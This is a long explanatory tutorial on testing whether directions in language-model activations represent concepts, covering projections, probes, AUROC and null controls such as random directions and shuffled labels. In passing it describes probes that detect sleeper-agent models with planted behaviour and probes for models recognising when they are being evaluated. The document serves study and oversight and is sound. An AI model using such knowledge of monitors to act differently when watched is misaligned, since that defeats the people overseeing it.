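# Testing a Feature Direction by Projecting Activations onto It

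## Directions, projections and what it means to separate cases

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. One of its most common tests examines whether a pattern in a language model's internal numbers represents a concept, such as truth, harm or being tested. The researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs them through the model, and computes a number for each text that measures how much of the pattern is present. If the numbers for the two groups separate, that is some evidence that the pattern represents the concept. The strength of that evidence, and the exact claim it supports, depend on details of the test that are easy to overlook. The practice goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced small linear classifiers, or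 probes, fitted to the layers of image-recognition networks, and compared them to thermometers.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers), then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and computes further. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

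An activation is the vector that a network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds to this vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model with 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers. A fifty-token prompt gives this model 1,300 activations, and the researcher has to choose which to examine.

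There is no reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to correspond to concepts. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior, so coordinate 517, for example, has no special standing. A direction is a more general thing to look for. It is a vector in activation space, usually scaled to length one, that combines all the coordinates with fixed weights.

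The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a high-level concept as a direction in activation space. The more strongly an input has the concept, the further its activation should lie along that direction.

Park, Choe and Veitch formalized the idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, and many papers now assume it, but it does not hold for every concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that the hypothesis can be tested only when someone specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept and the set of inputs. The choice of concept alone can determine the result. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with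 99% accuracy, but black pieces from white with only 62 to 75%. The lower accuracy had looked like evidence against linear representation.

### From an activation to a score

The projection of an activation a onto a direction d of length one is their dot product:

p = a · d = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Any activation splits into a part along d, which is p times d, and a part perpendicular to d. The projection keeps only the part along d. If the hypothesis holds for the concept in question, p measures how strongly the concept is present. Braun (2025) treats p as a continuous measure of strength in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

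Cosine similarity is a close relative. It divides by the length of the activation, written ‖a‖:

cos(a, d) = (a · d) / ‖a‖, so that p = ‖a‖ × cos(a, d)

A projection can thus be large because the activation points along d or because the activation is long. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses the cosine for this reason when it compares averages over different sets of texts. Length is a bigger concern at some positions than at others. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that it varies most when the earliest tokens of a prompt are included. At the last token, the choice between projection and cosine often matters little. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a direction that separates texts that follow a written rule from texts that break it, and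 the two scores performed within 0.001 of each other. Raw projections are not comparable across models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report that the average variance of a coordinate among texts with the same label is about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

Centring means subtracting a fixed reference vector, usually the mean activation, from every activation before projecting. It shifts every projection by the same amount, so it cannot change the distance between two groups. It can change cosines, because they measure angles from the origin. Activations tend to cluster away from the origin, and *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) shows that this shared offset can make vectors look nearly parallel whatever they encode.

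The sign of a direction is a convention that the analyst has to choose. AUROC, the usual summary of separation, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reversing the direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. Sadhu and colleagues used high scores to mean compliance, while the commercial-style safety classifiers they compared against used the opposite convention, and they added an explicit check to keep scores from being reversed unnoticed. Some analysts report whichever of the two values is larger, as *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* does for gene-expression scores. That number can't fall below 0.5, even for a meaningless score, so it is safer to choose the sign before looking at the test labels.

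The last step is pooling, which reduces many tokens to one score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the usual options. One is to use only the last token's activation, which in these models draws on all the tokens before it. Another is to average over tokens, which weights them equally and so dilutes a signal that only a few of them carry. A third is to take the maximum, which picks out brief, strong signals but is more sensitive to outliers. Because the dot product is linear, averaging gives the same score whether one pools before or after projecting. The order matters for the maximum. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* takes the largest value of each coordinate before scoring, whereas *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) takes the largest of the token scores.

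Sadeghi and Becker built directions for truthfulness and for sentiment from last-token activations in three models, then scored new texts either at the last token or by the highest-scoring token. Using the highest-scoring token did worse in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. They note that this shows a direction built at one position may not carry over to others, but leaves open how well a direction built from all tokens would do. Sadhu and colleagues' detector also depended on position, scoring about 0.95 when the text ended on the case description and 0.668 when they reordered it to end on the rule.

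### Where a candidate direction comes from

The most common recipe is the difference of means. Write μ₊ for the average activation of the positive texts and μ₋ for that of the negative ones:

d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Finding a direction by taking a difference of means needs little data. Sadhu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.888 with two pairs of texts, 0.939 with ten and 0.947 with twenty. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states that the method depends on everything else about the texts having a similar average in both groups. If the true statements in the sample are also shorter than the false ones, the difference of means is partly a direction for shortness.

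A probe takes its direction from a fitted classifier. Training chooses weights w and an offset b so that σ(w · a + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, comes as close as possible to the labels. The direction is then

d = w / ‖w‖

Unlike the difference of means, a probe accounts for how much activations vary within each group. In the Fisher discriminant, a classical formula that serves as a stand-in for a trained probe, the direction w is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance within the groups. If the means differ equally along two independent coordinates and one has four times the variance, it gets a quarter of the other's weight. With thousands of coordinates and fewer examples, Σ has no inverse, so researchers add a penalty (regularisation), whose strength determines where the direction falls between the discriminant and the difference of means.

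At the frugal extreme, a single contrast pair will do: two texts x₊ and x₋ that differ only in the property of interest.

d = (a(x₊) − a(x₋)) / ‖a(x₊) − a(x₋)‖

Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* built a detector for models with a planted behaviour from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with yes and once with no. Because the direction comes from only one pair, it also contains whatever distinguishes the word "yes" from the word "no", which no other pairs are there to average out.

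Other recipes need no activations. The final step of a language model multiplies the activation by a matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product with a row gives that token's score. Each row is therefore a direction that promotes a token. Galeone and colleagues averaged the rows r of a set A of tokens and subtracted the average over a contrasting set B:

d = (mean of r over A − mean of r over B) / (length of that difference)

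For refusal, A contained openers such as "No" and "cannot", and B contained "The" and "Yes". The subtraction removes the component that all tokens share, which makes up most of any single row.

A weight-derived direction of a different sort comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on narrower data. Let ΔW be the change this makes to one of the model's weight matrices. A singular value decomposition writes the change as a sum of simple pieces:

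ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, and d = uᵢ

For an input a, each piece adds σᵢ(vᵢ · a) times uᵢ to the output, so the uᵢ with the largest σᵢ are the directions along which fine-tuning has changed the output most. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use these directions to monitor fine-tuned models. The sign of each direction is arbitrary because, as *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) explains, replacing u and v with −u and −v leaves the matrix unchanged.

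These methods can produce different directions for the same concept. Galeone and colleagues built one direction from activations and another from the vocabulary to tell invented entities from real ones. Each separated the two kinds almost perfectly, yet the cosine between the directions was 0.11, so they were nearly at right angles. It is therefore risky to call a direction "the" direction for a concept just because it separates the cases.

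### The procedure

Anthropic and Sadhu and colleagues describe much the same routine for a direction that comes from activations:

1. Assemble two sets of labelled texts, one for building the direction and one for testing it, with no text in both.
2. Run the building set through the model and store the activations at a chosen token position and at one or more layers.
3. Compute the direction, scale it to length one and record which end counts as positive.
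4. If the layer, the pooling or a decision threshold is still open, settle it on further labelled texts that belong to neither set.
5. Run the test set through the model and store activations at the same layer and position.
6. Project each test activation onto the direction.
7. Compare the projections of the two groups.

For a weight-derived direction, the parameters replace the building set in the first three steps. Sadhu and colleagues split their pairs 40/20/20/20 to find the direction, choose the layer, set the threshold and run the final test, and they used the last portion only once. The choice of layer matters most near the input. Sadeghi and Becker's best directions for truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.886 at layer 4, 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28.

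A direction can score well on the texts used to build it even if it means nothing, so the building and test sets need to be separate. If a text t is one of n texts in the positive mean, its dot product with that mean contains the term ‖a(t)‖²/n, which comes from multiplying t's activation by itself. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) notes that this inflates the score even when the activations are random, and rebuilds the direction without t before scoring t. For ten random activations of 2,304 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the text's own term is about 230, while the other nine together contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of about 14.

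### A worked example

This example uses invented activations of only three numbers each. In the building set, the mean activation is μ₊ = (3, 2, 2) for true statements and μ₋ = (1, 0, 1) for false ones. The difference between the means is (2, 2, 1), which has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the unit direction is d = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The test set has eight new statements.

| Prompt | Label | Activation | Projection | Cosine |
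|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron is a metal | true | (5, 3, 2) | (10 + 6 + 2)/3 = 6 | 0.97 |
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 2, 3) | (8 + 4 + 3)/3 = 5 | 0.93 |
| Seven is odd | true | (2, 3, 2) | (4 + 6 + 2)/3 = 4 | 0.97 |
| Whales are mammals | true | (1, −1, 3) | (2 − 2 + 3)/3 = 1 | 0.30 |
| Spiders are insects | false | (3, 1, 1) | (6 + 2 + 1)/3 = 3 | 0.90 |
| Rome is in Spain | false | (1, 2, 0) | (2 + 4 + 0)/3 = 2 | 0.89 |
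| Ice is hotter than steam | false | (1, −1, 0) | (2 − 2 + 0)/3 = 0 | 0.00 |
| Six is odd | false | (−1, −1, 1) | (−2 − 2 + 1)/3 = −1 | −0.58 |

The true statements have a mean projection of 4 and the false ones a mean of 1, a gap of 3. To express this gap in standard deviations, we square each projection's deviation from its own group's mean. The squares sum to 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14 for the true statements and 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10 for the false ones. Dividing each sum by 3, one less than the group size, gives variances of 4.67 and 3.33. These average 4, so the standard deviation is 2 and the groups are 3/2 = 1.5 standard deviations apart. Statisticians call this quantity the discriminability index, or d′.

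AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one true and one false statement, in which the true statement scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Four true and four false statements make sixteen such pairs. The true statements that score 6, 5 and 4 score higher than all four false ones, which accounts for twelve pairs. "Whales are mammals", at 1, scores higher than only the two lowest false statements, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875. AUROC doesn't require a threshold. A threshold of 2.5, halfway between the building-set means, would classify six of the eight statements correctly.

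If both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, AUROC equals the standard normal cumulative distribution function at d′/√2. For a d′ of 1.5, this gives 0.86, close to the count. Real data can follow this formula closely. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) scored 1,999 pairs of a science question and a candidate answer by projection. Correct answers averaged 0.0255 and incorrect ones −0.0084, with standard deviations of about 0.048. The formula predicts an AUROC of 0.69 for this gap of 0.7 standard deviations, and the measured value was 0.693. The difference in means was real, but the two distributions still overlapped for most of their width.

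Reversing the sign of d in the example changes AUROC from 0.875 to 2/16 = 0.125. Centring on (2, 1, 1.5), the midpoint of the building-set means, lowers every projection by 2.5. This leaves d′ and AUROC unchanged, but the cosine for "Spiders are insects" drops from 0.90 to 0.45. Scoring by cosine instead of projection moves "Seven is odd" above "Paris is in France", though AUROC happens to stay at 0.875 here.

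### Three claims that a separation may be asked to support

If figures like these came from a real model and several hundred statements, the most modest conclusion would be that the label can be read from the activations. Alain and Bengio framed probes around the question of whether a given part of a network contains information about some factor. Supporting this conclusion requires a separation on fresh texts that clearly exceeds what a null control achieves. A null control is the same test with the hypothesised signal removed, for instance by using random directions, shuffled labels or an untrained network. The floor is the score that a direction with no relevant content reaches under the same scoring rules, and it can be well above 0.5.

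The claim that a direction tracks a concept is stronger than the claim that it separates the cases. True sentences may on average be more familiar than false ones, because similar sentences appear more often in the training text. Familiarity would then be a correlate of truth and could produce the separation by itself. A test set with obscure truths and familiar falsehoods helps to distinguish the two, while collecting more statements of the same kind does not, since they carry the same correlation. The gap between these two claims can be large. Sadhu and colleagues found a direction that separated compliant from violating cases with an AUROC of 0.952, but deleting the rule that the cases were supposed to comply with made no significant difference in any of twenty regulatory domains.

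Whether the model uses the direction to produce its output is a further question. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and observe that much of the literature conflates the two. A probe only measures activations, so it cannot show what later layers do with them. Showing that requires an intervention, in which a researcher adds, removes or swaps an activation's component along the direction and observes the model's output.

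- Adding: a′ = a + αd, where α sets the strength
- Removing: a′ = a − (a · d)d
- Swapping in the component of another input's activation s: a′ = a + ((s − a) · d)d

In the worked example, removing the component from "Iron is a metal" turns (5, 3, 2) into (1, −1, 0), whose projection is zero. If the model still treated the sentence exactly as before, that would be evidence against its using this direction, at least at this layer. In experiments by Galeone and colleagues, the difference of means separated invented entities from real ones perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model less likely to decline questions about invented entities, the opposite of what they wanted. They also repeated each intervention with a hundred random directions of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb a model.

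A successful intervention does not rule out the possibility that the direction represents a correlate of the feature, either. If a model's true-or-false classifications depend partly on how familiar a sentence is, then moving activations along a familiarity direction will change those classifications, even though that direction represents familiarity, not truth.

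## How much separation chance alone produces

Chance alone can produce a separation score above 0.5 in two ways. The groups of texts may differ in so many respects that almost any direction picks up part of the difference. Sampling noise can also produce a high score where no difference exists, when there are few texts or many attempts. An analyst can estimate both effects before running the test.

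### Random directions when the groups differ

Let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference between the mean activations of the two groups, and suppose that both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ. Along a unit direction u, the means lie |u · δ| apart and the variance within each group is uᵀΣu. The separation in standard deviations is therefore

d′ = |u · δ| / √(uᵀΣu)

For normally distributed projections, the AUROC is again Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Only the absolute value of d′ is specified, so d′ can be positive or negative.

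Now let u be random, with every orientation in a space of D coordinates equally likely. The dot product u · δ then behaves like a normal variable with standard deviation ‖δ‖/√D. The variance uᵀΣu averages tr Σ/D, where tr Σ (the trace) is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, and it stays near that average provided that no few directions hold most of the variance. When one divides the first quantity by the square root of the second, D cancels:

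d′ ≈ |Z| × r, with r = ‖δ‖ / √(tr Σ)

Here Z is a standard normal variable. The ratio r compares the distance between the groups with the total spread within them. How well random directions separate the groups depends only on r, so a larger activation space with the same r does not reduce the separation that chance produces.

The median of |Z| is 0.674, so when r = 0.7, a typical random direction has a d′ of 0.47 and an AUROC of about 0.63. Among 1,000 draws, the largest |Z| is typically about 3.39, which gives a d′ of 2.37 and an AUROC of about 0.95. In practice, the best random direction in one test on models with a planted behaviour scored 95.3%.

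The value of r depends on how widely the difference spreads over the coordinates. Suppose there are 2,304 independent coordinates with variance 1, and the group means differ by 0.7 in each. Then r is 0.7, and the difference of means separates the groups by 0.7 × 48 = 33.6 standard deviations. If the groups instead differ by 3 standard deviations in only one coordinate, that coordinate still reaches an AUROC of 0.98, but r is only 3/48, or about 0.06. A typical random direction then has an AUROC of 0.51, and the best of 1,000 reaches 0.56. Separation along random directions therefore reflects how broadly two sets of texts differ, and sets from different sources may differ in topic, length, format and vocabulary all at once.

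*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) derives the same ratio and checks it against real activations. If the separation were concentrated in one direction, r² would be about 1/D, but the measured value is two to three orders of magnitude larger. The formula predicts a mean AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, which corresponds to an r of about 0.25, and the observed mean was 0.599. The paper offers this only as an order-of-magnitude account. That caution is justified, since the ratio varies by a factor of 8.2 between models while the observed AUROC ranges only from 0.593 to 0.605. One possible cause of this mismatch is the assumption of equal covariances, which multiple-choice and free-form prompts do not satisfy.

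The condition about dominant directions can also fail, for example when one coordinate holds nearly all the variance and the groups do not differ in it. A random direction that gives this coordinate almost no weight will have very little noise, and so a large d′. The largest d′ among 1,000 random directions can then be much higher than the formula predicts, and even the typical d′ rises from 0.67r to about r. Projecting the stored activations onto 1,000 random directions and looking at the scores is safer than relying on the formula.

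### When there is no real difference

Suppose next that the activations of both groups come from the same distribution. Any direction chosen without looking at the test cases then has an expected AUROC of 0.5, but the score in a particular sample will vary around that value. With n₁ positive and n₂ negative cases, its standard deviation is

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂))

The formula follows from treating AUROC as a fraction of pairs. Each pair is a fair coin flip, with variance 1/4. Two pairs with no case in common are independent. Two pairs that share a case are not, because a case that outscores one opponent is probably a high scorer and will tend to outscore the next one too. It outscores both with probability 1/3, where independence would give 1/4, so the covariance is 1/12. Each pair shares a case with n₁ + n₂ − 2 others, and adding up the terms gives

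(1/4 + (n₁ + n₂ − 2)/12) / (n₁ n₂) = (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)

With 20 cases per group, the standard deviation is 0.092. Treating the 400 pairs as 400 independent observations would give 0.025, which is far too small. With 200 cases per group, the standard deviation is 0.029.

A test set as small as the worked example's eight invented statements can establish little. The AUROC in that example was 14/16, or 0.875. There are 70 ways to choose which four of eight ranked statements are the true ones, and 4 of the 70 give an AUROC at least that high. Chance alone would therefore reach 0.875 in about 6% of such tests, even with the sign fixed in advance.

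Trying several directions, or one direction at several layers, raises the best score further. The table gives the median best score when the sign is free and the attempts are independent. The first two columns of scores assume no difference between the groups and use a normal approximation. The last column assumes r = 0.7 and groups so large that sampling noise is negligible.

| Attempts | No difference, 20 per group | No difference, 200 per group | r = 0.7 |
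|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Many language models have about 32 layers. With 20 cases per group, a researcher who reports the best of 32 independent layers can expect an AUC of about 0.71 from pure noise, or about 0.69 if the sign was fixed beforehand. The expected AUC is somewhat lower in a real model, because each layer adds to the residual stream it receives and so the layers are not independent. Trying several token positions, pooling rules or recipes raises it again, because each adds another chance of a high score.

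The Bonferroni correction, the usual one for multiple comparisons, divides the significance threshold by the number of attempts. With 32 layers and a 5% threshold, the best layer must then reach about 0.79 with 20 cases per group, or 0.59 with 200. The correction is too strict when the attempts overlap heavily. Another option is to choose the layer on separate cases, as Sadhu and colleagues did, which leaves only one attempt on the test set.

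Adding cases lowers this kind of floor but not the kind in the last column. With 20,000 texts per group, sampling noise would vanish, but random directions at r = 0.7 would still reach 0.63 and 0.95. Small samples also distort the measured r. With 20 cases per group, chance differences between the sample means alone produce an apparent r of about √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.32.

### Directions fitted to a few cases

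So far the direction has been unrelated to the labels it is scored on, but a probe's direction w may be fitted to those labels. Suppose there are m cases, each with a D-coordinate activation a, where m is no larger than D and no activation is a weighted sum of the others. If each case is labelled +1 or −1, requiring w · a to equal the label for every case gives m linear equations in the D coordinates of w. These equations always have a solution, whatever the labels are, so a probe can separate the cases perfectly even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

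In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out what happens beyond that point. In the form that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives, the number of labellings of m points that a plane through the origin can separate is

2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, D−1)]

where C(m−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m−1. The points have to be in general position, which means that any D or fewer of them are linearly independent. An offset, which probes usually have, counts as one more coordinate. For eight cases with three-number activations and an offset, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128 of the 256 possible labellings, exactly half.

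Half of all possible labellings are separable when there are twice as many cases as coordinates, whatever the number of coordinates. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) shows that in high dimensions, almost every random labelling is separable below that ratio and almost none is above it. For Gemma 2-2B-it, with its 2,304 numbers and an offset, perfect separation of the fitting set means nothing for up to 2,305 cases and very little until the number approaches 4,610. Fewer labellings are separable when points are not in general position, as when they lie in two low-dimensional subspaces, and this may be true of real activations. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the exact number is then harder to determine.

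The difference of means has the same fault, because each text's own activation inflates its score. If 40 random activations with 2,304 independent coordinates are split arbitrarily into two groups of 20, the groups lie about 15 standard deviations apart along the line joining their means.

### Random directions as a control

The formulas rest on assumptions that real activations may break, so researchers also run null controls on the actual data. The simplest control tests whether the candidate does better than random directions on the same cases. Researchers draw a vector of D independent standard normal numbers, divide it by its length, and project the stored test activations onto it, repeating this a thousand times or more. Each draw has to go through the same steps as the candidate. If the candidate's score is the best of 32 layers, or the better of two signs, each random score has to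 be chosen the same way. A thousand draws take very little compute because the model does not have to process any text again.

The result is a distribution with which to compare the candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the standard estimate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the candidate's) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of null draws. The smallest value it can give is 1/(B + 1), or 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.001 for a thousand. Ten draws cannot give a value below 0.09.

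Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether six open-weight models, with about 7 to 49 billion parameters, distinguish being tested from ordinary use. They built their direction from 16 contrast pairs that presented a task as coming either from a real user or from an evaluator. They then measured how well it separated 100 real user conversations from 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.7 in every model. As a control, they drew a random direction at each layer under each of ten random seeds. The average AUROC for these directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of all six models, with a narrow band around it. They concluded that the separation was specific to their direction.

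The average score of random directions doesn't show how much separation chance alone produces, because it is 0.5 however much the groups differ. A random direction u is as likely as its opposite −u, and if one scores 0.8, the other scores 0.2. At r = 0.7, individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.18, so the average of ten would be 0.5 give or take 0.06. A thousand draws would typically include one at 0.95 or 0.05, but ten have only a 1% chance of including a direction from the most extreme thousandth.

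The width of the band is more informative. With 100 prompts per group, sampling noise alone gives single draws a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the bands are about that narrow, the best of a thousand random directions at one layer would reach about 0.64, still short of 0.7. In that case, the narrow spread is why the control favours Heidari and colleagues' reading. Comparing the candidate's best layer with the best layer of each random draw would have settled the question.

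Elsewhere, the same paper uses a stricter baseline to test whether a prompt's projection predicts how far the model's output shows awareness of being tested, as rated by another language model. It compares the strongest correlation at any layer with the maximum over ten random seeds. Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124) exceeded this baseline, and the other four models fell below it.

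*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports a wider spread. On 120 held-out items, its probe for being tested reached an AUROC of 0.8136 at the best layer, against 0.4764 ± 0.1023 for ten random directions at that layer. If 0.1023 is the standard deviation of single draws, it is about twice what sampling noise would produce with 60 items of each kind, so random directions pick up some real difference between the groups. The probe's score is about three of these standard deviations above 0.5, which is good evidence if the direction and layer were fixed in advance. But the best of a thousand random directions would be expected to reach about 0.82, so a score of 0.81 would not count as a discovery after a search through that many candidates.

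### Shuffled labels and the test for concept activation vectors

Random directions are an imperfect control because they can point anywhere in the space, including the many directions in which activations hardly vary, while a fitted direction tends to lie along directions in which they vary more. Shuffling the labels and refitting keeps the fitting procedure the same and removes only the link between texts and labels.

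A researcher can shuffle the labels in two ways. The first is to shuffle all the labels before splitting the data, then repeat the whole analysis. The scores show what the procedure achieves when labels and activations are unrelated. They should scatter around 0.5 once the sign is fixed, and a clearly higher average suggests that some texts are in both the building set and the test set. The second is to shuffle only the building labels and keep the true labels on the test set. This produces meaningless directions that still follow the main variation in the activations, so they can score far from 0.5 when the test groups differ broadly. With contrast pairs, the shuffle should swap labels within pairs, because otherwise the shuffled groups also differ in topic.

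The most developed argument about this control comes from image recognition. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector, which is the weight vector of a probe that separates images of a concept, such as "striped", from random images. To test whether the concept matters to a class such as "zebra", they computed for each zebra image whether a small step along the vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the fraction of zebra images for which it would, so 0.5 indicates no consistent effect. This score measures the sensitivity of the output rather than the separation of two groups, but the problem of chance is the same, because even a random set of images yields a vector.

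As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues refit the vector, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random images each time. They then used a two-sided t-test, with a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, to test whether the average score differed from 0.5.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, objected that this test understates how much scores vary when the concept is irrelevant. Suppose the 500 scores average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the average is 0.10/√500, or 0.0045, so the t-test places 0.55 eleven standard errors from 0.5. But all 500 vectors share the same concept images, so refitting doesn't measure how the score would change with a different, meaningless set of images. If meaningless sets give scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 0.55 could easily arise by chance. The variation can be larger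 still near the output. Pfau and colleagues note that if the rest of the network is linear, a step in a given direction affects every image equally, so any vector has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1.

They use a permutation test instead. They shuffle the labels in the concept set, refit the vector, compute its score, and repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real vector's score. They then apply a Bonferroni correction to the results. They also change the score, replacing the infinitesimal step with a finite one and measuring the change in the class probability.

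To count false positives, they chose combinations that seemed unrelated: colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark". The original method found a significant effect in every case, even after correction. Theirs found one in 5% of the colour cases and 13% of the texture cases before correction and in none afterwards. For the texture cases they also varied the test and the score separately, without correction:

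| Significance test | Finite-step score | Original TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Label permutation | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

With either score, random directions produced more false positives than shuffled labels, as one would expect if random directions are too easy to beat. Switching to the permutation test while keeping the original score still gave 60% false positives. These percentages are consistent with a total of only 15 tests (three textures at five layers), and nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises a shark.

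Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild conditions that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this rate on images, tables, text and image-text models. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stops falling as N grows, because the score depends on the sign of each input's sensitivity, and when the sensitivity is close to zero, that sign can flip however precisely the vector is known. They therefore advise splitting a fixed set of random examples into several runs and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs.

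In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) agree about the cause but reject the remedy. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so an input with near-zero sensitivity contributes about one half. They then use all the examples to compute a single vector. Under a model with normally distributed noise, one setting of their score has the same mean as the average over several runs and no larger variance.

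A stable score is easier to reproduce, but stability is different from significance. Both papers study how much a score changes when one concept's vector is estimated again, whereas Pfau and colleagues' objection concerns the scores that irrelevant concepts receive. As the variance between runs shrinks, a t-test against 0.5 becomes more likely to give a significant result for a meaningless concept. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the significance test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors, which comes closer to addressing Pfau and colleagues' objection.

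### Control tasks

A direction may score well on fresh texts because it reflects which words or topics go with which label. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to measure how well a probe can do in this way. Their probes predicted a word's grammatical role from its activation. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. Probes with a hidden layer were about as accurate as linear ones on the real task but much better at memorising, so their accuracy was weaker evidence about the activations.

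This differs from shuffling labels text by text, which would give the same word conflicting labels and leave nothing to memorise. To test a direction meant to represent truth, one could randomly label each city in a set of geographical statements "true" or "false", build a direction from some of the statements, and test it on other statements about the same cities. A score well above 0.5 would mean that the recipe can pick up the identity of cities. If cities are associated with the real labels in the original data, part of the original score may come from city identity. This can happen even with linear directions, because by Cover's result a direction with an offset can fit any labels on up to D + 1 distinct words.

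### Untrained networks

The last control runs the same texts through a network of the same design with random weights, then repeats the whole analysis, including fitting the direction. It shows how much of the separation depends on what the trained network learned and how much was already available in the text.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT (a language model Google released in 2018) with random weights. The experiment ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through this network, averaged the activations over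 tokens, and correlated each principal component (a main axis of variation) at each layer with the review's sentiment. Several components passed the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, and a probe also predicted sentiment more accurately than chance.

The paper deliberately reports uncorrected correlations, which it describes as unlikely to survive correction. For example, 240 tests (20 components in each of 12 layers) would produce about 12 such findings from noise. The probe's success, however, probably reflects real information. An untrained network still gives each word its own random vector, so the average over a review depends on which words it contains. Because "awful" and "wonderful" shift this average differently, a fitted direction can recover the label from the activations even though the network has had no training.

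*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained networks with probes on 100 random versions of those networks. With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT did far better than random guessing, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For grammatical roles, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

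A third experiment, on the small open language model Pythia-160m, kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly and clearly outperformed the random ones by the end of the network. Which weights to randomise depends on the claim being tested, and randomising only the layers measures what they add to the geographic information that training already stored in the word vectors.

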